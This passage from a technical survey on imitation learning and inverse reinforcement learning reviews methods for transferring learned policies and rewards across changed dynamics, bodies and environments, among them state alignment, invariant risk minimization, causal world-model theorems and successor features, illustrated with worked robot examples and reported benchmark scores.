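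Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, added ways to recover from drift. One network predicts the state the demonstrator would visit next, and an inverse model finds the action. A second network, the critic, gives higher scores to states that are more common in the demonstrations than in the learner's runs. The policy then maximizes

$$\text{critic's score} \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s)\big)$$

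where $p$ favors actions close to the one the inverse model suggests, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. The critic is there to pull the learner back when it has drifted too far for the next-state predictions to be reliable.

Liu and colleagues took demonstrations from the standard simulated ant and gave them to ants with altered bodies.

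| Learner's body | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | State alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the density | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| One tenth the density | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |
| Front legs a quarter shorter | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |

Cloning scored highest on the light ant, where the old actions evidently still worked. On the heavy ant, state alignment scored ten times as much as cloning. Liu and colleagues had also doubled the gearing of that ant's motors, which presumably made it strong enough to follow the original path. The table is weak evidence against inferring rewards, because their version of AIRL performed badly even when the body stayed the same. On the standard one-legged "hopper", it scored about 3, while the demonstrator scored 3,566.

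In a harder test, the ant had to learn to cross a maze from demonstrations by a simple moving point. The two bodies share almost nothing except a position, so Liu and colleagues had the program match only the two position coordinates. After a million training steps, the ant succeeded 80 percent of the time.

### Matching states without matching actions

An inverse model must find an action for every step of the demonstrated path. A looser approach lets the learner practise, using any actions, until it visits roughly the same states as the demonstrator. The simplest version is GAIL with a discriminator that is given states but not actions.

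Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, found that ignoring actions was not enough to correct for different dynamics. They gave the learner a single demonstration of 1,000 states and changed the learner's body. State-only GAIL scored 923 on a half-cheetah with twice the density, down from 5,974 with the original body, and 810 on a hopper with three times the joint friction, down from 2,130.

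Their own method adds an intermediate target. The program keeps the five runs in which the learner's states came closest to the demonstrator's, and trains the policy to imitate those runs with AIRL. As the learner improves, better runs replace the old ones. The justification is a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[f] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[f] - L\,W(\rho^*,\tilde\rho)$$

Here $\rho^*$ describes how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action, and $\tilde\rho$ does the same for the stored runs. The function $f$ is the one AIRL learns, $L$ limits how steeply it can change, and $W$ is the distance between $\rho^*$ and $\tilde\rho$. If that distance is small, a function that scores the stored runs highly must also score the demonstrator highly. In practice, the program can compare only the states, because the demonstrator's actions are missing.

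With this method, the dense half-cheetah scored 3,975 and the high-friction hopper 2,084. A likely reason for these results is that the learner imitates only behavior it has already produced with its own body and actions. On the unaltered half-cheetah, the method did somewhat worse than state-only GAIL, scoring 5,240 compared with 5,974.

If the learner cannot reach a demonstrated state, these methods train it to reach a nearby one, which may be useless. A robot whose arm is slightly too short to put a cup on a shelf, for example, might end up holding the cup a centimetre from the edge. Visit counts can also hide differences in performance. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a demonstrator completes 100 fast cycles of a movement and a learner completes 10 slow ones in the same time. Both may spend similar shares of their time in each position.

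### When the demonstrator has accidents

Matching states can even make a learner copy accidents. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a three-state problem. Suppose a robot can roll to a charging point, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or into a pit, which gives −1 per step forever. The demonstrator always aims for the charging point but slips into the pit 10 percent of the time. The learner's wheels never slip, so to match the demonstrator's visits it must choose the pit one time in ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected total discounted reward is 7.2, instead of the 9 it would get by always choosing the charging point.

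In general, Viano and colleagues prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $d$ is the largest difference in transition probabilities, added up over the possible next states. In the example $d$ is 0.2, so the bound is 18. That is also the whole difference between always charging and always falling into the pit, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

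Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. If the opponent has control 10 percent of the time, its moves account for all the visits to the pit, and the learner can match the demonstrator while choosing the charging point whenever it has control. There is no opponent at deployment, so the learner collects the full reward of 9.

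This works perfectly only when the opponent is as disruptive as the real mismatch. In Viano and colleagues' grid simulations, the method did better than standard IRL as the demonstrator's environment became noisier, but sometimes slightly worse when there was little noise. A rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics would help set the opponent's strength.

Viano and colleagues also give a test of whether the learner can match the demonstrator's visits at all. It checks whether a set of linear equations for the learner's action probabilities has a solution. They present the test as necessary and sufficient, but the equations allow negative probabilities, so a learner can pass the test and still be unable to match the demonstrator. Suppose the learner's two actions reach a room 60 and 40 percent of the time, and the demonstrator reached it 90 percent of the time. "Probabilities" of 2.5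 and −1.5 solve the equations, although no real policy can reach the room more than 60 percent of the time.

### One policy for a range of dynamics

With demonstrations from several environments, the engineer does not need to invent an opponent. RIME, which Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, trains one policy to stay close to all the demonstrators at once:

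$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_j \lambda_j(s)\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi_E^{j}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_E^{j}$ is the demonstrator in environment $j$, $D$ measures the difference between two policies, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight given to demonstrator $j$. The learner trains in all of these environments. At each step, the training program scores it against the demonstrator it resembles least, so it cannot score well by imitating only one.

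Chae and colleagues collected demonstrations from a hopper at 50 and 150 percent of normal gravity, and in a second experiment at 100 percent as well. They tested each policy at 21 gravity levels between 50 and 150 percent. The scores are each policy's average and worst results over those levels.

| Method | Demonstrations at two levels of gravity | Demonstrations at three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,130 / 649 | 799 / 448 |
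| GAIL, demonstrations pooled | 1,798 / 959 | 2,905 / 2,290 |
| RIME | 2,887 / 2,332 | 3,164 / 2,316 |

RIME did much better than pooled GAIL with demonstrators from two levels of gravity, but adding a third level closed most of the gap. The way of combining demonstrators therefore mattered much less once they were more varied. The clone, which could not practise, did worse with the extra demonstrations, perhaps because the demonstrators' actions conflicted.

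RIME needs a skilled demonstrator in every training environment. It also assumes that one policy can suit them all. This seems roughly true for hopping under different gravity, but it is false for opening a door that may have an invisible lock, unless the policy has a memory of what happened when it pushed. Conflicts between the actions that different environments require may be why RIME did worse than ordinary cloning on one of the two kinds of environment in Villin and colleagues' comparison.

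### Translating between bodies

All these methods compare the learner's states with the demonstrator's, so the two must describe their situations in at least some of the same terms. An arm with two joints and an arm with three have no common list of joint angles. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, therefore learned two maps. One, $m_S$, converts the learner's state into a corresponding state of the demonstrator, and the other, $m_A$, converts the demonstrator's action into one for the learner. The learner's policy is then

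$$\pi_L(s) = m_A\big(\pi_D(m_S(s))\big)$$

where $\pi_D$ is a policy cloned from the demonstrator.

To train the maps, an engineer collects demonstrations of several practice tasks on both bodies. The demonstrations can differ in speed and starting position. The combined policy has to reproduce the learner's own demonstrations, while a discriminator checks that the converted movements look like the demonstrator's real ones. The state map's average error was 0.057 for two versions of a pendulum, compared with 0.72 for the best alternative. It was 0.092 for an arm described from two viewpoints, compared with 5.12.

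Kim and colleagues also trained maps between the two-joint and three-joint arms on reaching tasks, then used them for a block-pushing task without further practice. Across their tests, converted demonstrations were about as useful as demonstrations on the learner's own body. State alignment did even better, but the learner practised in a simulator of its environment, which the maps do not require.

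The maps depend on the two bodies having a similar structure where the task requires it. If a person uses a joint that the robot lacks, a map can merge the extra positions when the task doesn't require that joint, but no correct map exists when it does.

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, avoid the need for practice tasks. Their method, which Stuart Russell helped develop, compares distances within each body's own movements, using the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*:

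$$\min_{u} \sum_{x,x',y,y'} \big|d_D(x,x') - d_L(y,y')\big|^2\, u_{xy}\,u_{x'y'}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the demonstrator's state-action pairs, $y$ and $y'$ are the learner's, and $d_D$ and $d_L$ are the distances within each set. The weights $u$ specify which of the demonstrator's points correspond to which of the learner's. The method turns each point's contribution to the mismatch into a reward, which the learner maximizes by reinforcement learning. In simulations, one demonstration from an agent with a different body was enough to train the learner.

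A learner that matches only distances can't distinguish a path from its mirror image. If the demonstrator goes 3 metres to a corner, turns left and goes 4 metres to the goal, a learner that turns right at the corner matches every distance but ends up in the wrong place. Even when the two environments have the same structure, Fickinger and colleagues' theorem guarantees only a policy with the same internal distances as an optimal one. They found that repeating the training with different random seeds eventually produces an optimal policy, but someone has to recognize which run got it right. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative for cases where some corresponding points are known in advance. A few such points could rule out the mirror image.

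### Demonstrations the learner cannot follow

Another response to unreachable states is to drop the demonstrations that contain them. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, score each demonstration for feasibility. The program places a simulated learner at the demonstration's starting state and uses an inverse dynamics model to follow the demonstration as closely as possible. It then measures the average distance $F$ between the two paths and calculates

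$$w = 1 - \frac{F - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

with $w$ kept between 0 and 1. The lower threshold $d_{\min}$ allows for errors in the inverse model. If the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5, a demonstration that the learner can follow to within 0.2 gets a score of 0.75, so it still counts for something. A second score lowers the weight of demonstrations that earn less than others from a similar starting point. For this, the program needs the total reward of every demonstration, which ordinary imitation learning does not use.

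In one test, a robot arm that could move only three joints had to carry an object past an obstacle. Of its 1,000 demonstrations, only 10 were good demonstrations from the same arm. Another 495 came from a poorly trained version of that arm, and 495 came from an arm with seven working joints that could take routes the learner could not. Weighting the demonstrations by both scores earned a higher reward than every other method, in simulation and on a real arm. State alignment did poorly, but infeasible routes were only part of the reason, because it also has no way to ignore bad demonstrations.

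Filtering out a demonstration also discards what it reveals about the goal. For example, a demonstration of a person carrying a parcel upstairs gets a low score for a wheeled robot, because the robot cannot climb stairs. If the robot had inferred where the parcel should go, it could take the lift.

### Copying or inference

These methods have features of both policy copying and reward inference. Liu and colleagues describe theirs as a combination of cloning and IRL, and Viano and colleagues' algorithm assigns an explicit reward to every state. Matching states also requires assuming that the demonstrator cares about outcomes rather than movements. Restricting AIRL's reward to states requires the same assumption.

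How much this method infers depends on what the engineer includes in the state. If the state includes every joint angle, the learner must reproduce the demonstrator's posture as well as the result. The ant could learn from a moving point because Liu and colleagues had decided that only position mattered, which the program did not infer from the demonstrations.

At the locked door, an inverse dynamics model would have no action that leads to the far side, so it would probably return a push. A state-matching learner that can practise does better, but it may still push at the door before taking the corridor. In a demonstrated run, with the door open, the starting square, the far side and the charging point each get a third of the visits. Suppose the learner maximises the overlap between its own shares of visits and these. If it takes the corridor immediately, it visits five squares, two of which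 were in the demonstration, so the overlap is 2/5. If it pushes at the door once first, the starting square gets a third of its visits, as in the demonstration, and the overlap rises to 1/2.

It therefore collects 5 points, one fewer than a planner with the true reward and far more than the clone. The learner wastes a push because it gives the charging point no more weight than the square in front of the door, and so also copies the time the demonstrator spent on that square.

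## Imitation algorithms that look for stable causes

A cloned policy can also learn to rely on cues that usually appeared alongside the right action but didn't contribute to the demonstrator's success. The policy then fails when those cues no longer accompany the right action. This happened to the robot that pulled books the wrong way when it saw a white background. Several methods try to find the cues that led the demonstrator to act, because those should remain reliable in more environments.

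### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the network can predict most of the driver's actions by braking when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing prompts the policy to start braking. The same network drives well if an engineer masks the dashboard, because it then has to respond to a pedestrian ahead. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the latching problem.

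To reproduce the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's input in five simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, for instance, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Clones that received it either needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted new demonstrations better than the other clones but played worse.

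De Haan and colleagues also reprint driving results from Wang and colleagues that show the same pattern without an artificial cue. When the input included the car's recent path, prediction error on new demonstrations fell, but the average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49.

To fix this, their program first trains one network to imitate the demonstrator with any subset of the inputs. Each training step hides a random subset and indicates which inputs remain. Each subset is a hypothesis about what caused the demonstrator's actions, and the 14 inputs of the hopper task allow 16,384 of them. The program then tests these hypotheses by intervention. It can let the policies act and ask the expert about the states where they disagree most, or it can run policies with different subsets and record the total reward. A regression estimates how much each input helps, so the program does not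 have to try every subset.

Running the policies identified the true causes in the hopper task within tens of episodes, while GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to perform as well. Asking the expert also helped in the hopper task and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it did not work on the video games. Both versions did worse when the experimenters scrambled the inputs so that each number mixed causes with irrelevant cues.

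The more successful version must observe the true reward of each run, which ordinary imitation does not require. The tests also kept the environment the same, so they did not measure transfer.

### Cues that stay reliable

Demonstrations from several environments can expose a misleading cue without any intervention. Suppose a robot watches people choose between a door and a corridor in two buildings. It can read an imperfect lock sensor and see whether the hall light is on. In the first building, the caretaker usually switches on the light when unlocking the door, so the light predicts people's choices very well there, but it predicts them poorly in the second building. The robot has 800 demonstrations from the first building and 200 from the second.

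| Cue | Right in first building | Right in second building | Right in pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock sensor | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Hall light | 95% | 60% | 88% |

A clone trained on the pooled data favors the light, and if the two cues make independent errors, it follows the light whenever they disagree. In a third building where the light is right only 10 percent of the time, the clone is also right only 10 percent of the time, while a policy that followed the sensor would still be right 80 percent of the time.

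Whether the clone follows the light or the sensor depends on the share of runs from each building. With equal numbers of runs from both, the light would be right 77.5 percent of the time, and the clone would follow the sensor. The clone would follow the light if more than four sevenths of the runs came from the first building.

An invariance rule keeps a cue only if its link to the person's action is the same in every training environment. It therefore keeps the sensor and drops the light, however many runs come from each building. This lowers accuracy in the first building by 15 percentage points. The rule would also keep a light that happened to be right 80 percent of the time in both buildings, because a cue can be stable across the training data without causing the action.

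Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training objective for neural networks:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e} R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $e$ is a training environment, $\Phi$ extracts features from the input, $w$ predicts the answer from those features, and $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The constraint requires one predictor to be the best in every environment. In the example, the best weight for the sensor in a standard logistic model is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in both buildings. The best weight for the light is 2.94 in the first building and 0.41 in the second, so no single weight is best in both.

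Because this problem is hard to solve directly, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty for each environment where a small change in $w$ would reduce the error.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRMv1, by training a network to sort images of handwritten digits into low and high. The digit's shape predicted the label 75 percent of the time in every environment. Its color predicted the label 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 percent of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training on the combined data from both training environments gave 17.1 percent accuracy in the test environment, and IRMv1 gave 66.9 percent. A network given only gray images reached 73.0 percent.

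### Invariant imitation

In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) applied the idea to cloning. Their learner uses demonstrations recorded in at least two environments and cannot practise. They assume that the recordings include everything that affected the demonstrator's choices.

One network, shared by all the environments, extracts the features that should determine the action. A separate network for each environment extracts everything else, which Bica and colleagues call noise. A classifier is trained to identify which environment a recording came from using the shared features, and the shared network is trained to prevent this. The networks are also trained so that the two sets of features together predict the next observation and neither set contains information about the other. The policy then learns to imitate the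 demonstrator from the shared features alone. A final term in the training objective discourages actions that the learned model predicts will lead to observations unlike the demonstrator's.

In three control tasks, the misleading inputs were copies of real ones, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. In the test environments, the multipliers were random numbers between −1 and 1. The method consistently outperformed cloning and three other offline methods, whether or not those four used the IRMv1 penalty. It also did best in a video game that the experimenters rotated 10 degrees left or right during training and kept upright in the test.

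The task on hospital records was to predict when clinicians put patients on a ventilator. The experimenters added cues that matched the clinicians' action with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 in the training environments and 0.8 in the test environment. The invariant policy agreed with the clinicians 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.3 percent for cloning and 79.4 percent for the best alternative. These figures don't measure whether patients did better.

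These tests suit the method because the experimenters built the misleading cues to fit its assumptions. The method assumes that the features that matter have the same dynamics in every environment and that only the noise can behave differently. This assumption is especially restrictive for transfer, and locking the door breaks it.

Hiding the environment from the classifier can also remove a useful cue. If people lock the door more often in one building, the lock sensor helps identify the building, so training pushes the shared network to discard the sensor's readings. Arjovsky and colleagues had raised this objection to matching the distribution of features across environments. Their rule allows the readings to vary between buildings, as long as a given reading predicts the same action in each.

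### How many environments are enough?

The rule can fail when there are too few environments for the number of misleading cues. Suppose that in the first building, choosing the door instead of the corridor goes with a rise of 3 in the brightness reading and 1 in the noise reading. In the second building, the rises are 1 and 3. Each reading's rise differs between the buildings, but the sum of the readings rises by 4 in both. If the readings are equally variable, the sum passes the invariance test, although it will mislead the robot in a building where both links are reversed.

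Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved this for a model in which observations are a linear mixture of stable and changing features. With infinite data from each environment, the ideal objective finds the best stable predictor if and only if there are more environments than changing features. With 20 changing features, the learner would need at least 21 environments. If it has fewer, a predictor that relies on changing features achieves lower training error than the best stable one, so the objective selects it.

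Their result for nonlinear data is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that ignores the changing features on almost all the training data but uses them when the environment is sufficiently different. It incurs almost no penalty, and distinguishing it from the correct predictor could take exponentially many examples. Its accuracy can fall almost to zero where the misleading correlations are reversed. The theorem doesn't show that training usually finds such a predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues had found that two environments were enough in several experiments, including the digit test, which had only one misleading cue.

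Later work attributes part of the problem to the IRMv1 approximation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can behave very differently from the ideal objective even in very simple environments. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) finds that IRMv1 can fail even with enough environments if there is too little data from each. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) adds a penalty to IRMv1 for differences in error between environments, and proves that the combination avoids many of IRMv1's failures.

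Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, instead blame the objective. They reverse the condition, requiring the average feature for each label to be the same in every environment. Their practical version has a guarantee for linear problems but still requires enough environments. These fixes have not produced a dependable general method. According to *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024), no variant had generally beaten well-tuned pooled training on new environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) again found IRMv1 unreliable and proposed another replacement.

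### Invariant rewards

An inferred reward can also rely on misleading cues. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) treats the misidentified rewards found by Tien and colleagues as the same kind of confusion. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) therefore adds the IRMv1 penalty to reward learning. It treats each demonstrator, or group of demonstrators, as an environment and assumes that all demonstrators share a goal but have different habits.

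In a small grid, demonstrators took three routes to the same corner, with most runs following a single route. Standard IRL overfitted to the demonstrated paths, while the reward learned with a penalty for each group of runs reflected the different routes. When the reward is built from features, each group's penalty is the squared distance between its feature totals and those predicted under the learned reward, so even a group with few runs can influence the result.

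Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for five simulated robots, changed the robots' body masses and trained new policies on the frozen rewards. The table shows the true reward those policies earned with rewards learned by AIRL. The middle column gives the results with a standard penalty that makes the reward network smoother.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
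|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

For the walker, hopper and half-cheetah, smoothness alone accounts for most or all of the improvement. The invariance penalty adds more for the ant and humanoid, and it gave the highest score on all five robots with two other reward-learning methods. But results varied widely between runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty strength separately for each robot, which would be difficult without access to the true reward. They learned the rewards with SAC, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues blamed for AIRL's poor transfer, so the first column may understate what AIRL can do.

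The main comparison does not include a cloned policy, so it shows that a penalty can improve an inferred reward but not that the reward transfers better than a cloned policy. The penalty also can't distinguish the goal from a habit that every demonstrator shares. If everyone brings the spoon to a patient's mouth from the front, the direction of approach looks as stable as the goal.

### What a robust agent must know

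Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assumed instead that an agent already copes with changes in its environment and asked what its behavior reveals about its knowledge.

Suppose a robot decides whether to put a rain cover on a parcel, and scores 1 if the choice suits the conditions and 0 otherwise. An experimenter tells the robot that a sprinkler will wet the parcel with probability $q$, and that otherwise the parcel will get wet only if it rains. As $q$ rises, the robot starts using the cover at $q = 0.375$. If it acts optimally, the total chance of rain or sprinkling at that point must be one half. The robot's forecast for the natural chance of rain, $p$, therefore satisfies $0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5$, so an observer can infer from its choices that $p = 0.2$.

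Richens and Everitt generalized this procedure. Their agent is told what has changed and acts optimally after every local change to the variables in its environment, including random mixtures of changes. A local change might fix a variable at one value or shift it by a set amount. For almost all such problems, the agent's policies are enough to work out which of the variables that affect its score cause which others, and with what probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and for small losses in score its error grows in proportion to the loss. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy after any of these changes.

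The proof assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the relevant part of the world, such as using the rain cover, which does not affect the rain. It does not cover the robot at the door, because pushing changes where the robot is. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that extension.

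Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that do affect their surroundings. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ smaller goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$, with

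$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a door opens on 90 percent of pushes, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of that probability is within 0.045 of the truth. An observer obtains the estimate by offering the robot pairs of incompatible goals, such as at least 85 successful pushes in 100 or fewer than 85. The robot's choice shows which outcome is more likely, and the observer locates the probability by moving the threshold until the choice changes.

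The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and dynamics that stay the same. The agent must also see the full state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this requirement. The length of the goals matters too. Richens and colleagues also proved that a policy that is optimal only for one-step goals need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

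### Copying, inferring and world models

Neither theorem depends on how the agent was trained. A cloned policy that succeeds at enough long goals contains a model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it. This weakens the simple distinction between planners that model the dynamics and clones that only repeat learned behavior. The result applies to broad policies, such as the goal-conditioned ones that Gammelli and colleagues describe, but not to the clone that only learned to push at one door.

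The theorems support reward inference less than they might seem to, because the model they recover describes how the world works, not what anyone wants. Richens and colleagues' method takes the goal as given and infers the model from the policy, whereas IRL infers the goal from a policy and a model. A robot with the door reward could have a perfect model of the world and still pursue the wrong goal.

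Both kinds of learner are also limited by their training data. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. Varied source dynamics help identify rewards, and they can also provide the missing causal information to a cloned policy.

The 2025 theorem concerns success in one fixed environment. A robot that can reach many goals while the door is unlocked has learned that pushing opens it, which stops being true when someone locks the door. The 2024 theorem covers changes in the environment, but it assumes an agent that already adapts to them, so it doesn't show whether copying policies or inferring rewards is the better way to build such an agent.

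## Combining learned rewards to solve new tasks

Suppose a robot has learned from one person to deliver parcels and from another to spare the carpet, and its owner now wants it to do both. No single inferred reward or cloned policy covers the combined task. But if both rewards use the same features, the robot can describe the task by giving those features new weights. It may also be able to reuse its existing policies instead of planning from scratch.

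### Successor features

The most common way to do this comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. A policy's *successor features* are the expected discounted totals of those features when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on:

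$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Averaging $\psi$ over the starting states and the policy's first actions gives the feature totals in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. The weights do not appear in $\psi$, so the agent can learn it once for a policy and then score that policy on any new task with a few multiplications.

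For the delivery robot, the features might be deliveries made and units of carpet damage. Policy 1 is fast and totals 10 deliveries and 8 units of damage. Policy 2 is careful and totals 7 deliveries and 1 unit of damage.

| Weights on deliveries and damage | Score of policy 1 | Score of policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 and −0.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

The careful policy is better whenever a unit of damage costs more than about 0.43 deliveries.

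The robot doesn't have to follow one policy all day. *Generalized policy improvement* chooses, in each state, the action with the highest value under any known policy:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Suppose the robot works through a carpeted wing and then a tiled one, where it can't damage anything. It chooses between speed and care once in each wing. Policy 1, which is fast, makes 5 deliveries in each wing, while policy 2, which is careful, makes 4 on the carpet and 3 on the tiles. With weights of 1 on deliveries and −1 on damage, the combined policy is careful on the carpet and fast on the tiles. It makes 9 deliveries with 1 unit of damage and scores 8, more than either policy alone.

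Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than the best one in the library, if the stored totals are exact. They also bound how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Big)$$

Here the $w_j$ are the weights of tasks the agent has already solved, $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the largest feature vector, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$, no estimation error and a solved task at a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most 2. This guarantee is useful if rewards lie between −1 and 1, because totals can then range from −10 to 10.

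In one of their simulations, an agent collected objects in four rooms over 250 tasks, and the value of each kind of object changed from task to task. It earned more than twice as much as an agent that reused old policies without successor features, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another, an arm practised reaching for 4 targets and also got better at reaching for 8 others. But the experimenters had supplied the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the agent didn't have to discover what the new tasks might involve.

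### A library of policies at the locked door

The dynamics stayed the same in all of these tests. If they change, the stored totals become wrong, even if the weights are still right.

Suppose the robot from the first section has one policy that uses the door and another that uses the corridor, and its features are arrivals and steps. If someone locks the door, the robot's stored totals still favor it, so the robot keeps pushing, as the clone did.

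If the robot re-estimates the totals, the corridor policy scores higher, so the robot takes the corridor. Re-estimating may take much less computation than planning a route, but it helps only if the library already contains a policy that works despite the lock.

### Inferring the features from demonstrations

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) infers the features as well as the weights. It learns from runs by several agents pursuing different goals in the same environment. Each run is labelled with the agent that produced it but not with that agent's goal.

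The learner first clones each agent $k$, using a policy of the form

$$\pi^k(a|s)\propto\exp\big(\Psi^k(s,a)\cdot w^k\big)$$

It then works backwards from the totals to features that all the agents share, by subtracting what comes later:

$$\Phi(s,a)\approx\Psi^k(s,a)-\gamma\,\Psi^k(s',a')$$

The inferred reward for agent $k$ is $\Phi\cdot w^k$, though potential shaping can still distort it. When the learner has its own task, it estimates the task's weights from the rewards it receives and applies generalized policy improvement to the demonstrators' policies and its own.

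In a grid of colored coins, the learner earned the maximum reward on all four new tasks after a single practice episode. SQIL, an imitation method, needed 100 episodes on three of them. Without any practice, the learner scored only 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 out of 1 on those same three tasks, because it needed some feedback to find the right weights for combining its old skills.

In a highway simulation, the copying methods, cloning and SQIL, learned fastest when the other drivers had the same goal as the learner. When the other cars stood still while the learner had to accelerate, copying them worked badly, and Filos and colleagues' method did about as well as reinforcement learning that used no demonstrations. Their method did best when the drivers had mixed preferences.

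The learner can also acquire features before it sees a demonstration. In *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022), it first practises several tasks with known rewards. It then watches a demonstrator with an unfamiliar goal and infers new weights, adjusting its successor features where necessary. In one test, it practised picking one kind of fruit per task, and the demonstrator then picked 80 percent red fruit and 20 percent orange fruit. With less than a third of the demonstrations, the method surpassed the other methods' final results. After 10,000 demonstrations, it still earned 15 points fewer than the demonstrator's 40.

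Household tasks usually arrive one at a time. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that learns to load a dishwasher and later to set a table. Breaking a wine glass is bad in both tasks, so the robot should not need to learn this twice. Their program writes the reward weights for task $t$ as

$$\theta^{(t)}=L\,s^{(t)}$$

where the columns of $L$ are reward components that all tasks share, and $s^{(t)}$ specifies how much of each component the task uses. A penalty keeps most entries of $s^{(t)}$ at zero. Each new task refines the components, which can also improve the rewards for earlier tasks.

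They tested the method on 100 tasks in a grid of colored objects and measured its performance on new layouts. After enough tasks, it inferred more accurate rewards and produced better policies than learning each task separately. Its inferred rewards for earlier tasks also improved without further demonstrations of those tasks. The experiment shows that sharing components helps IRL, but it doesn't compare IRL with copying policies, because all the methods tested infer rewards.

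### Matching totals without keeping a reward

Successor features can also be used to copy a demonstrator's behavior without producing a reusable reward. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, train a policy until its feature totals match the demonstrator's. At each stage, the gap between the totals supplies temporary reward weights:

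$$w\propto\psi^{E}-\psi^{\pi}$$

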